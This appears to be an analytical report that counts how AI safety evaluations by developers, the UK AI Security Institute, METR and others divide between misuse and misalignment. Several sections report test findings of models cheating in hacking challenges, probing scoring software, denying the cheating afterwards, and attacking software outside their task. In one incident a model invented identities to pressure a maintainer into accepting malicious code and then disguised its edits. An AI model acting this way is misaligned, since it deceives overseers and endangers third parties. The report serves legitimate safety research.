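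The study also can't settle how testing divides between misuse and misalignment, because it has so few relevant questions that the result depends almost entirely on which labels are accepted. The researchers grouped the labels under the code's four main risks and counted 1,595 questions for cyber offence, 3,396 for CBRN and 844 for loss of control. Loss of control makes up 14% of the combined total for these three risks, but both misuse figures include the same 1,353 questions about lawlessness. If misuse covers only the 48 questions labelled as offensive cyber or CBRN, the share for loss of control rises to 95%. If the questions labelled as misalignment, most of which test ethical theory, are then removed, the share falls to 39%.

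The choice of benchmarks matters more than any of these details. Prandi and colleagues say they knew that companies also used specialised testers such as METR and Apollo Research. They chose popular public benchmarks to show how little these could contribute to proving compliance with the code. The study supports that claim, but not the paper's broader statement that developers are not testing for the capabilities that most concern safety researchers. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had listed Google's five tests of whether a model could get around oversight.

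The researchers' table of widely used benchmarks includes a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The test was directly relevant to CBRN, so its omission from the final six is hard to explain, even on the study's own terms. If it was the Virology Capabilities Test, its 322 questions would have raised the CBRN count from 17 to 339.

### Later counts of public benchmarks

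*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) started from safety benchmarks instead. It selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them by the code's four main risks. All four had at least some items, which confirms that the gaps in *Bench-2-CoP* came partly from the choice of benchmarks.

Emmerson and colleagues say that coverage is still uneven, and their grading figures show roughly how much. Two language models each graded the same 12,039 responses from the tested models. Of these, 6,605 concerned manipulation, 3,000 cyber offence, 1,884 CBRN and 550 loss of control. Excluding manipulation, loss of control accounts for about 10% of the responses. These figures leave out multiple-choice answers, which didn't need a judge, so they aren't a count of the 1,188 items. The proportions also partly reflect the study's design.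 To rate models, the researchers capped how many items each benchmark could contribute and chose those they thought gave the clearest evidence.

The project also shows how easily item counts can grow without covering new subjects. The researchers tested each model on every item in its original form, in four variations and in a simulated workplace scenario, which turned 1,188 items into about 7,100 per model.

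*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) counted whole benchmarks, sorting 210 of them by how well researchers already understood the risk. Of these, 170 (81%) used fixed prompts to look for a predefined problem, such as a known kind of jailbreak or social bias. Another 33 searched for new examples of familiar risks. Five covered problems documented in other branches of machine learning but mostly ignored in safety testing, and two looked for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

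This division cuts across the one between misuse and misalignment, so it doesn't give a share for either. But it suggests which kinds of misalignment a count of benchmarks will miss. Yu and colleagues mention goal-seeking that emerges unexpectedly as one discovery from the open-ended group, and a benchmark of fixed prompts is poorly suited to finding such behaviour.

### Biology tests at eight companies

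Counts are easier to interpret within one risk, because the tests are more alike. For Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Ho and Berg (2025) surveyed eight companies' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found ten tests for Claude Opus 4, five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Meta gave no details of its tests, and the other four companies had released nothing on the subject.

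The June 2025 survey's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI match the Future of Life Institute's listing from the following month. Separate counts can agree when they treat test suites the same way, and both of these counted LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, as one test. Anthropic reported results for four parts of LAB-Bench, and counting each part would raise the total for Opus 4 from 10 to 13.

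Ho and Berg also recorded the kinds of test. Four of Anthropic's ten tests, two of OpenAI's four and four of Google's five were automatically graded questions with fixed answers. Three of Anthropic's other tests used red teaming or compared people working with and without a model. Zhang notes that automated tests are broad and repeatable but capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse. Counting every test equally therefore understates the difference between Anthropic and Google.

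The public benchmarks also differ in how much evidence they provide. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative because it targets practical laboratory knowledge. WMDP was closer to a science quiz, and part of LAB-Bench tested whether models could find artificial errors in published protocols, although an attacker could look up the correct version. Leading models had also come close to the maximum score on WMDP and LAB-Bench, so of Google's three public biology benchmarks, only the virology test still separated strong models from weaker ones.

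In their survey, Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought the tests made the risk plausible enough that Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Opus 4. The tests mostly did not cover two important obstacles: the physical skills people learn by doing laboratory work, and access to equipment.

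By July 2026, the order of the companies had changed. The second column below comes from the Future of Life Institute's listing, so small differences may be due to who did the counting.

| Company | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 7, plus tests by two outside organisations |
| Google | 5 | 2 named benchmarks, open-ended questions and red teaming, plus outside tests |
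| Meta | Mentioned, no details | Tests of knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and agents' scientific skills |
| xAI | None | Tests in 5 subject areas |
| Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek | None | None |

Anthropic's test count halved, but the loss of information was probably smaller. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic kept the virology exam, longer virology tasks, expert red teaming and the DNA-screening test, and added a test on designing biological sequences. LAB-Bench is no longer on the list, but strong models had nearly mastered it. The absence of a trial with human participants matters more than the absence of LAB-Bench. Anthropic had run two such trials for the previous model, Opus 4.6.

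One of the tests OpenAI added has three questions on each of 52 protocols that experts had written down. OpenAI now leads on the number of tests, but the Future of Life Institute found no mention since the GPT-5 card of a randomised trial with people, the kind of evidence that was missing in 2025.

Google's reporting comes closest to filling that gap. It includes preliminary results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work using either AI models or only the internet. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older than the model Google was releasing.

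The best models are scoring higher on the virology exam. In mid-2025 the highest score was o3's 43.8%, about twice the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged on questions in their own specialities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts leading models at around 52% and says they could still improve considerably before the test stops being useful. It also reports that only Anthropic runs trials measuring how much a model helps experts, and that nobody has standardised them, so an outsider can't repeat one company's trial on another company's model.

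## What do government institutes test and publish?

Between January and October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published 12 blog posts mainly about misuse and eight mainly about misaligned behaviour or the oversight of models, a misalignment share of 40%, compared with 43% in 2025. The mix of misuse posts changed much more, as cyberattacks replaced safeguards as the main subject. The American institute and the international network account for a smaller part of this count, and their joint tests with AISI have mostly covered misuse.

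### AISI's posts by year

The AI Security Institute lists 97 posts from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026: 23 from 2024, 33 from 2025 and 41 from the first ten months of 2026.

AISI's category labels can't be used to separate misuse work from misalignment work. Its "Red Team" label covers both a post on jailbreaking and the study of whether models would sabotage safety research, and 27 posts, including the main cyber evaluations, have no label in the list. Labels also change, as with AISI's software for isolating AI agents, which an older page on its website filed under "Autonomous Systems" and the list now has under "Engineering".

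The count below therefore goes by each post's title and one-sentence summary, under these rules:

- Each post gets one category.
- Partnerships, grants, events, plans and progress reports count as organisation.
- General-purpose tools and statistics count as methods, as do posts about the security of AISI's own computers.
- Any other post goes to the danger it addresses, whether it describes a test or a defence.
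- A post about what models did without being asked counts as misaligned behaviour, even if the task was hacking.
- Posts that evaluate models or review risks without singling out one danger have their own row.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 26 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraud and other crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguards against misuse and attack | 0 | 6 | 1 |
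| Autonomy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Misaligned behaviour and oversight | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Several dangers, or none singled out | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Influence on people, and society | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Methods and tools | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Organisation | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 41 |

The first four rows count as misuse. Leaving out autonomy, the misalignment share is 43% for 2025 and 40% for 2026. Counting autonomy as misuse lowers these to 40% and 36%, and counting it as misalignment raises them to 47% and 45%. 2024 has only one post each for misuse and misalignment, which is too few to calculate a useful share.

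In 2025, six of the eight misuse posts concerned safeguards, and no post was mainly about what models could do in a cyberattack. In 2026, eight posts were about cyber, partly because the models improved quickly. In its July 2026 post on open-weight models (those anyone can download), the AI Security Institute says two models tested that April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. The institute published a separate post on each.

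Since the list ended, AISI has published more, including a new cyber test on 1 December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) the next day, and its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Adding these three gives nine posts on misalignment and 13 on misuse, so misalignment accounts for 41% of the total.

### The borderline posts

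The 2026 calculation includes only 20 posts, so reclassifying one changes the share by five points. The table shows the share recalculated for the most debatable choices, with one changed at a time.

| Change to the 2026 count | Misalignment | Misuse | Misalignment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Leave out the post on AI for cyber defence | 8 | 11 | 42% |
| Add the post on grants for alignment research | 9 | 12 | 43% |
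| Add the posts on sycophancy and on whether AI admits to being AI | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Count the two autonomy posts as misalignment | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Count conduct in cyber tests as cyber | 4 | 16 | 20% |

The post on cyber defence addresses the danger by explaining how defenders can use AI, but doesn't test for that danger. The grants post is about misalignment, but it announces funding for other people's research. AISI puts the posts on sycophancy and disclosure in its human influence category, though both are about how a model tends to behave. OpenAI's reports treat sycophancy as close to misalignment.

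One of the autonomy posts introduces a benchmark for whether agents can break out of a sandbox. The other describes an agent that AISI placed in a sandbox. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Both posts are about what agents can do, but escape is also one of the ways people could lose control of a model.

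The largest change comes from four posts about model behavior during hacking exercises: one on cheating, the report on the July incident, a later analysis of that incident, and the study of GPT-6 Astra. Coding them by type of test rather than by subject halves the misalignment share. Counting autonomy as misuse too lowers it to 18%. Making all the other changes in the table together raises it to 54%. A misuse majority on AISI's blog is therefore likely, but less secure than the misalignment majority in Anthropic's system cards, which held under every rule.

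A few other cases matter less than they seem to. The October 2026 post on filtering biological models' training data describes a safeguard, but counts as misuse either way. A 2025 post on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data, could count as neither danger. It is under safeguards here because AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* assigns such attacks to the team working against misuse. Leaving it out would raise the 2025 share from 43% to 46%. A 2024 post on evaluating "scientific assistants" may well come from the work on biology, but its title and summary mention only a method.

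### Hacking tests that also measure conduct

AISI's December test is an ordinary capability evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The institute did not plant a route for an attack. The model started on a machine connected to the network, but without a network login, and had to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research division.

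GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result is evidence of what someone with unrestricted access to these models might achieve against a small network, but it doesn't show whether a model would attack anything without being asked.

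A long hacking test also produces a record of every step the model took, and AISI has begun to search these records for misconduct. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a route the task was not meant to allow. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. In the capture-the-flag challenges AISI used, some models searched the internet for the answer without being prompted to cheat. Others, also unprompted, attacked the machine they were running on or probed the scoring software to see whether it would leak the solution.

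AISI used another language model to review each run and flag cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had already identified. The monitor can still miss cheating, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
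|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 represents 67 of 475 runs, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that training details matter more.

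When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to trying to cheat, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

The same runs therefore produce both a hacking score and a misconduct rate, and the score is accurate only if the misconduct is caught. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result and says that, as far as it knows, undetected cheating has not inflated any of these results. So the July post is partly about quality control for misuse tests. This report counts it as misalignment because it is about whether models do what people intended, but it could reasonably be classified as a post on methods.

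### From an accident to an experiment

The incident later that month occurred while AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. The comparison was not designed to measure conduct. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, and AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, the day Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

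The AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

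These numbers are nine of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 and one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they shouldn't be read as rates of misbehaviour. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions were part of one connected series and one agent publicly posted instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the agent believe the task could not be solved within its rules. AISI does not think the error fully explains the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting on real people.

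A simulation avoids some of these problems, since researchers can repeat it and no outsider can be hurt. In September AISI reported on simulations in which models could carry out a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people's systems depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack, on software outside the scope of its security task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. As in the July evaluation, AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity.

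Confusion about permission may explain some of the 29.2%. Astra often asked before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. So confusion doesn't fully explain the attacks, although "occasionally" is much weaker evidence than a rate. AISI says the study's main limitation is that signs of simulation may have changed how the model behaved.

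OpenAI's test of the same two models, reported in the GPT-6 Astra system card, gave the opposite ranking. Sol attacked the surrounding systems in more than half of its runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because the scenarios had different temptations and instructions. But a reader who saw only one result would reach the wrong conclusion about which model generally behaves better. A count of tests or posts doesn't show this conflict, because each evaluation adds one to the total regardless of its result.

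The July incident also interrupted the testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations afterwards, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. The list has no new cyber capability post between late July and the end of October. Over the same months AISI published three posts on misaligned behaviour, all from cyber tests or simulations of them. The pause probably partly explains the gap in cyber capability posts, though a three-month gap could have other causes.

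### What AISI's reports and plans list

Four documents from 2024 and 2025 show how AISI has described its own coverage.

| Document | Misuse | Autonomy | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation update, May 2024 | Cyber, chemistry, biology, safeguards | Agents' capabilities | Not named |
| Plan for mitigations, March 2025 | Safeguards | Not a separate subject | Control and alignment |
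| Research agenda, May 2025 (risk domains) | Cyber, dual-use science, crime | Replication and loss of control | An aim of the autonomy team |
| Trends Report, December 2025 | Cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards | Software tasks and autonomous behaviour | No spontaneous harmful behaviour found |

The summary of AISI's first technical post, the May 2024 update, lists only capabilities and defences against users. The institute's published testing therefore began almost entirely on the misuse side, with autonomy as the exception.

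A year later, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed six domains of risk. Three are kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, other crime, and dual-use science (scientific ability that could serve both medicine and weapons). The others are autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Misuse domains therefore outnumber those for autonomy and misalignment combined by three to one, a wider gap than in the posts.

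The methods under those headings are more mixed. For cyber, AISI had built more than 80 automated evaluations and also had experts work with a model to find the upper limit of its ability. By the time AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the suite had 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also used simulated networks, including one that takes 32 steps to break into, which GPT-5.5 managed in two of ten attempts.

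For crime, AISI instead measured how willing models were to help. It collected requests for technical help with offences such as embezzlement, reworded them to create a large set, and had a language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The agenda describes a high proportion of substantial answers as a high "propensity to comply". This is a propensity test in a misuse domain, so counting every propensity test as a misalignment test would misclassify it.

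The autonomy team tested models' abilities to learn about loss of control. It broke self-replication down into smaller skills and built 50 tasks to cover them. In one task, the model has to complete a legitimate job while smuggling out a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, without another language model noticing. The team also wanted to find out whether models were inclined towards severely misaligned actions, but most of the evaluations it described building tested what models could do. Posts on how models actually behave came later. The first in the list to announce misalignment results for specific models dates from November 2025, and five more on models' behaviour followed in 2026, not counting the incident report.

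*The Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of this testing in December 2025. Its most striking results were in cyber and biology, where the AI Security Institute reported that models had begun to complete cyber tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience, and that they outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. On autonomy, models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% in late 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists safeguards and human influence as the report's other main subjects.

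The report covered misalignment much less. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* says that AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model it tested had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour. AISI described the incident the following July as the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A count based only on the Trends Report would therefore miss much of what AISI has since published on misalignment.

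Biology has the opposite problem. It is a main subject of the Trends Report and a domain in the agenda, yet AISI published no post mainly about it until 26 October 2026, when it published two. AISI was testing in this area throughout. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, describes biosecurity exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic that exposed dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards. The agenda says it will give no details of the work on dual-use science. The row for chemistry and biology is therefore the least reliable in the count, and correcting it would lower the misalignment share.

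The examples in the AI Security Institute's (AISI) current description of its research also leave out chemistry and biology. Of the seven areas listed, two concern misuse (cyber misuse and safeguards) and two concern misalignment (alignment and control). The other three are autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Misuse and misalignment have equal counts largely because chemistry and biology are missing.

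### What the change of name changed

AISI changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name suggested a turn towards malicious users and national security, and Beaumont says that it reflects a "clearer, more focused remit". AISI's posts offer some support for such a turn. It published no posts mainly about crime in 2024, two in 2025 and one in 2026. The May 2025 agenda also lists criminal misuse as its own domain.

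However, the institute kept working on misalignment after the renaming. A month later, it was hiring for three teams working on technical solutions. The safeguards team dealt with misuse, while the control and alignment teams dealt with loss of control. The institute published six posts on misaligned behaviour and oversight in 2025, all after the renaming, compared with one in 2024. AISI now calls monitorability, the extent to which monitors can catch a system misbehaving, a priority research area.

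Most of the 2024 posts are about the institute itself or its tools, so they are a poor baseline for judging the effect of the new name. Misalignment posts could have increased under either name, as models became able to act on their own for longer. The count does show that the institute still published work on misalignment after the word "security" entered its name.

### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, and its stated priorities lean more clearly towards misuse. When the Commerce Department announced the change that June, it told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

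CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, followed from that second task. It compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and censorship. The security tests checked whether an attacker could hijack an agent built on the model, and whether a jailbreak could make the model answer harmful requests. Under the rules used for AISI's posts, these would count as tests of safeguards against misuse and attack. The censorship tests fit neither misuse nor misalignment, because a model that repeats its government's position may be doing what its developer intended.

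The two institutes' joint work has narrowed. In late 2024 they jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and neither report's title names a specific danger. Their joint assessment in July 2026 covered only the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. In a similar comparison that month, AISI, working alone, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

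Comparisons like these are easier to make for capability than for conduct. A hacking score means roughly the same thing for every model, but a ranking by conduct can reverse from one scenario to the next, as the two tests of Astra and Sol show. An institute that is asked how far foreign models lag behind will therefore tend to produce misuse tests, whatever it thinks about misalignment.

### Joint tests by several countries

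Government institutes also test together through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its July 2025 exercise tested AI agents in two strands. Singapore's AI safety institute led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the one on cybersecurity.

The Singapore-led strand covered nine languages and tested how safely models behaved as agents and how well other models could judge that behaviour. Fraud and cybersecurity belong mainly under misuse. Leaks are harder to classify because an agent may reveal private data after an attack, through an ordinary mistake, or while pursuing its task in a way nobody intended. The exercise had no strand on sabotage, deception or evading oversight.

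The participants wanted to learn how to test agents, and in particular what goes wrong when institutes in different countries try to run the same test. They did not treat the scores as the main result. AISI's two 2026 posts about the network's meetings cover similar topics, including good practice in evaluation and open questions. Both posts are classed as organisation, so they count towards neither misuse nor misalignment in the 2026 share.

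## Which risks do independent evaluators test for?

Independent evaluators appear to focus on misuse in developers' accounts, but not in METR's own publications. OpenAI and Meta reported 13 engagements with non-government evaluators for their leading models of spring 2026, and 11 concerned misuse. Only one of the 22 risk assessments METR lists on its website does.

### A matrix of evaluators and risks

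Most evaluators test for one kind of risk. SecureBio, for instance, tests biological capabilities, and Irregular tests hacking. The table below shows which non-government evaluators examined which models in 2026. The entries for GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark come from the Future of Life Institute, which combined a company survey with information from system cards for its July 2026 index. The others come from Anthropic's system cards and METR's list of reports, *Featured Research*.

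| Evaluator | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Safeguards against misuse | Autonomy and AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5, Muse Spark | – | – | – | – |
| Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Muse Spark | – | – | – | – |
| Irregular | – | GPT-5.5, Muse Spark | – | – | – |
| Gray Swan, FAR.AI | – | – | GPT-5.5 | – | – |
| Scale AI, HandshakeAI | – | – | Muse Spark | – | – |
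| METR | – | – | – | GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 | – |
| Apollo Research | – | – | – | – | GPT-5.5, Muse Spark |
| Andon Labs | – | – | – | – | Mythos 5 |

Google can't be placed in the table because it didn't say which tester covered which risk. It told the institute that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were among the outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that external testing covered CBRN, cyber, loss of control and manipulation. Apollo probably ran the tests for strategic deception, since that is its speciality.

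Anthropic named only one outside evaluator for Opus 4.7, the UK's AI Security Institute. Z.ai said it had commissioned no external testing, and the Future of Life Institute found no outside evaluators named for models from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

### Counting engagements

An engagement here means one evaluator examining one model release for one of the five subjects in the table. It counts once even if the evaluator runs several tests or tests both early and final versions. OpenAI, for example, gave its assessors both early versions and final candidates of GPT-5.5. Work on a later release counts as a new engagement.

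The counts exclude cases where an evaluator had access to a model but didn't test it. For example, METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment of AI research and loss of control.

| Count for GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark | Misuse | Misalignment | Misalignment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All engagements | 11 | 2 | 15% |
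| Without Meta's four biosecurity engagements | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| Without the four safeguard engagements | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| Without either group | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Organisations instead of engagements | 9 | 1 | 10% |

Some of the biosecurity engagements may have been advice rather than testing, because Meta used them partly for threat modelling and for interpreting results. The safeguard engagements tested whether people could get a model to give harmful help, not how capable it was. The misalignment share of engagements comes close to the misalignment share of pages in the developers' reports (41% for GPT-5.5 and at most 38% for Muse Spark) only when both groups are left out, which leaves five engagements.

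The number of engagements also depends on how many specialisms each risk involves. A developer may need three or more outside organisations to test for biology, hacking and jailbreaks, but Apollo alone can test for several forms of deception. Counting government institutes would mostly increase the misuse total, because the American and British institutes both tested GPT-5.5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities.

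A count based only on the survey would miss the AI Security Institute's alignment tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Anthropic's survey answer lists the institute's tests only under cyber, but the model's system card also has a section on its alignment tests. The survey form names models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but several companies described newer ones in their answers, so anyone counting has to check which release each answer covers.

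Developers also pay individual outsiders to find weaknesses, and the rewards that target specific dangers are for misuse. Anthropic's programme on harmful biological questions offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to make GPT-5.5 answer all five questions in a biology challenge. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour.

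### What OpenAI sends outside

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment. In the first, evaluators apply their own methods to a model before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI gives five examples of what they examined:

- long-horizon autonomy
- scheming
- deception and the subversion of oversight
- the planning of laboratory work
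- offensive cyber skills

Two of these concern misuse, two misalignment and one autonomy. The split is more even than in the GPT-5 system card, where misalignment took up 33% of the pages, excluding those on autonomy. But these are only examples, and counting scheming and deception as one subject would also put misalignment's share at 33%.

OpenAI's examples of the other two forms are entirely about misuse. One is an outside review of how it tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious actor could train the model further until it became highly capable in biology or cybersecurity, so it tried this itself. Few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its methods and results. It changed its training process in response to some of their recommendations and published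 its reasons for rejecting others.

The remaining form of outside work is probing by subject-matter experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of experts test their own biological scenarios on a version of each model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Counting more kinds of outside work therefore increases the share of OpenAI's external testing that concerns misuse.

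### External and internal pages

Outside evaluators supplied all the misalignment results in one earlier OpenAI report, but they now supply few. The table shows how many pages cover outsiders' misalignment tests, compared with all the pages on misalignment for OpenAI and the whole alignment chapter for Anthropic.

| System card | Pages on external tests | Misalignment pages | External share |
|---|---|---|---|
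| o3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Probably 1 | 9 | 11% |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 91 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 | 73 | 1% |
| Mythos 5 | 6 | 119 | 5% |

The GPT-5.5 figure is based on the assumption that the one page the Future of Life Institute cites separately is Apollo's. The Mythos 5 figure includes three pages on the AI Security Institute's findings about monitoring the model's reasoning.

By GPT-5.5, OpenAI had developed several in-house alignment tests, so outsiders' share fell even though Apollo was still testing.

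The institute's listing shows that the Opus 4.7 card has two pages on external cyber tests and four on external alignment tests, so misalignment has 67% of the external pages. Counting engagements instead of pages would give 50%, because one government institute did both kinds of test. Anthropic's own biology and cyber tests take up another 14 pages, so external tests account for about an eighth of the misuse pages.

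### METR's own list

METR's list runs from March 2023 to September 2026 and contains 15 model evaluations and 7 other assessments. The table sorts them by subject, based mainly on their titles.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 22 September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and AI research | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Misalignment and oversight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Misuse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 |

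The only misuse entry is METR's summary of its part in the gpt-oss review. All the model evaluations count as autonomy entries, because METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* describes them as evaluations of autonomous capabilities.

This count depends more heavily on how autonomy is classified than any other count in the report so far. Across all four years, the misalignment share is 23% if autonomy counts as misuse, 83% if it is left out, and 95% if it counts as misalignment. Counting it as misalignment is closest to METR's own view of its work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) presents the GPT-5 evaluation as an assessment of whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases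 of cheating.

Adding the list to a tally of system cards would count some work twice, such as METR's GPT-5 evaluation. Some reports cover more than one model, so the 15 evaluations cover at least 19 models. The list leaves out METR's testing of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes in that model's system card.

### Why the outside portfolio differs

Developers often use outside evaluators for skills they lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment is particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may lack the necessary data or expertise. Weapons-related biology is one such area. The forum also says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so one evaluator's choice of subject, or its lack of staff for a particular release, can visibly change the totals.

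Payment may lead evaluators to focus on the tests developers want to buy. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. In the survey, it listed METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. It did not include Apollo, Irregular or SecureBio in that list, although it said none of them had governance ties. Google also pays its evaluators. METR accepts free access and computing credits from companies but no compensation, so it has more freedom to choose what it studies. That freedom still depends on other funding, such as grants. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought funding for work on capabilities, risk assessment and the monitoring of AI behaviour.

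The two kinds of testing benefit from different kinds of access. OpenAI gave its cyber and biology testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safety measures. It let several other organisations read the model's reasoning, which might contain signs of scheming or sandbagging that were absent from its answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the raw reasoning, a version with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. Such access depends on the developer's cooperation. Developers were involved in 12 of METR's 15 model evaluations, and the other three were all of DeepSeek or Qwen models.

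Timing is a greater problem for misalignment tests than for misuse tests, because a misaligned model can do harm before release. OpenAI and Google gave outside evaluators at most two to three weeks of access before release. OpenAI's external tests finished after many of its staff had begun using the model, while Meta's finished before broad internal use.

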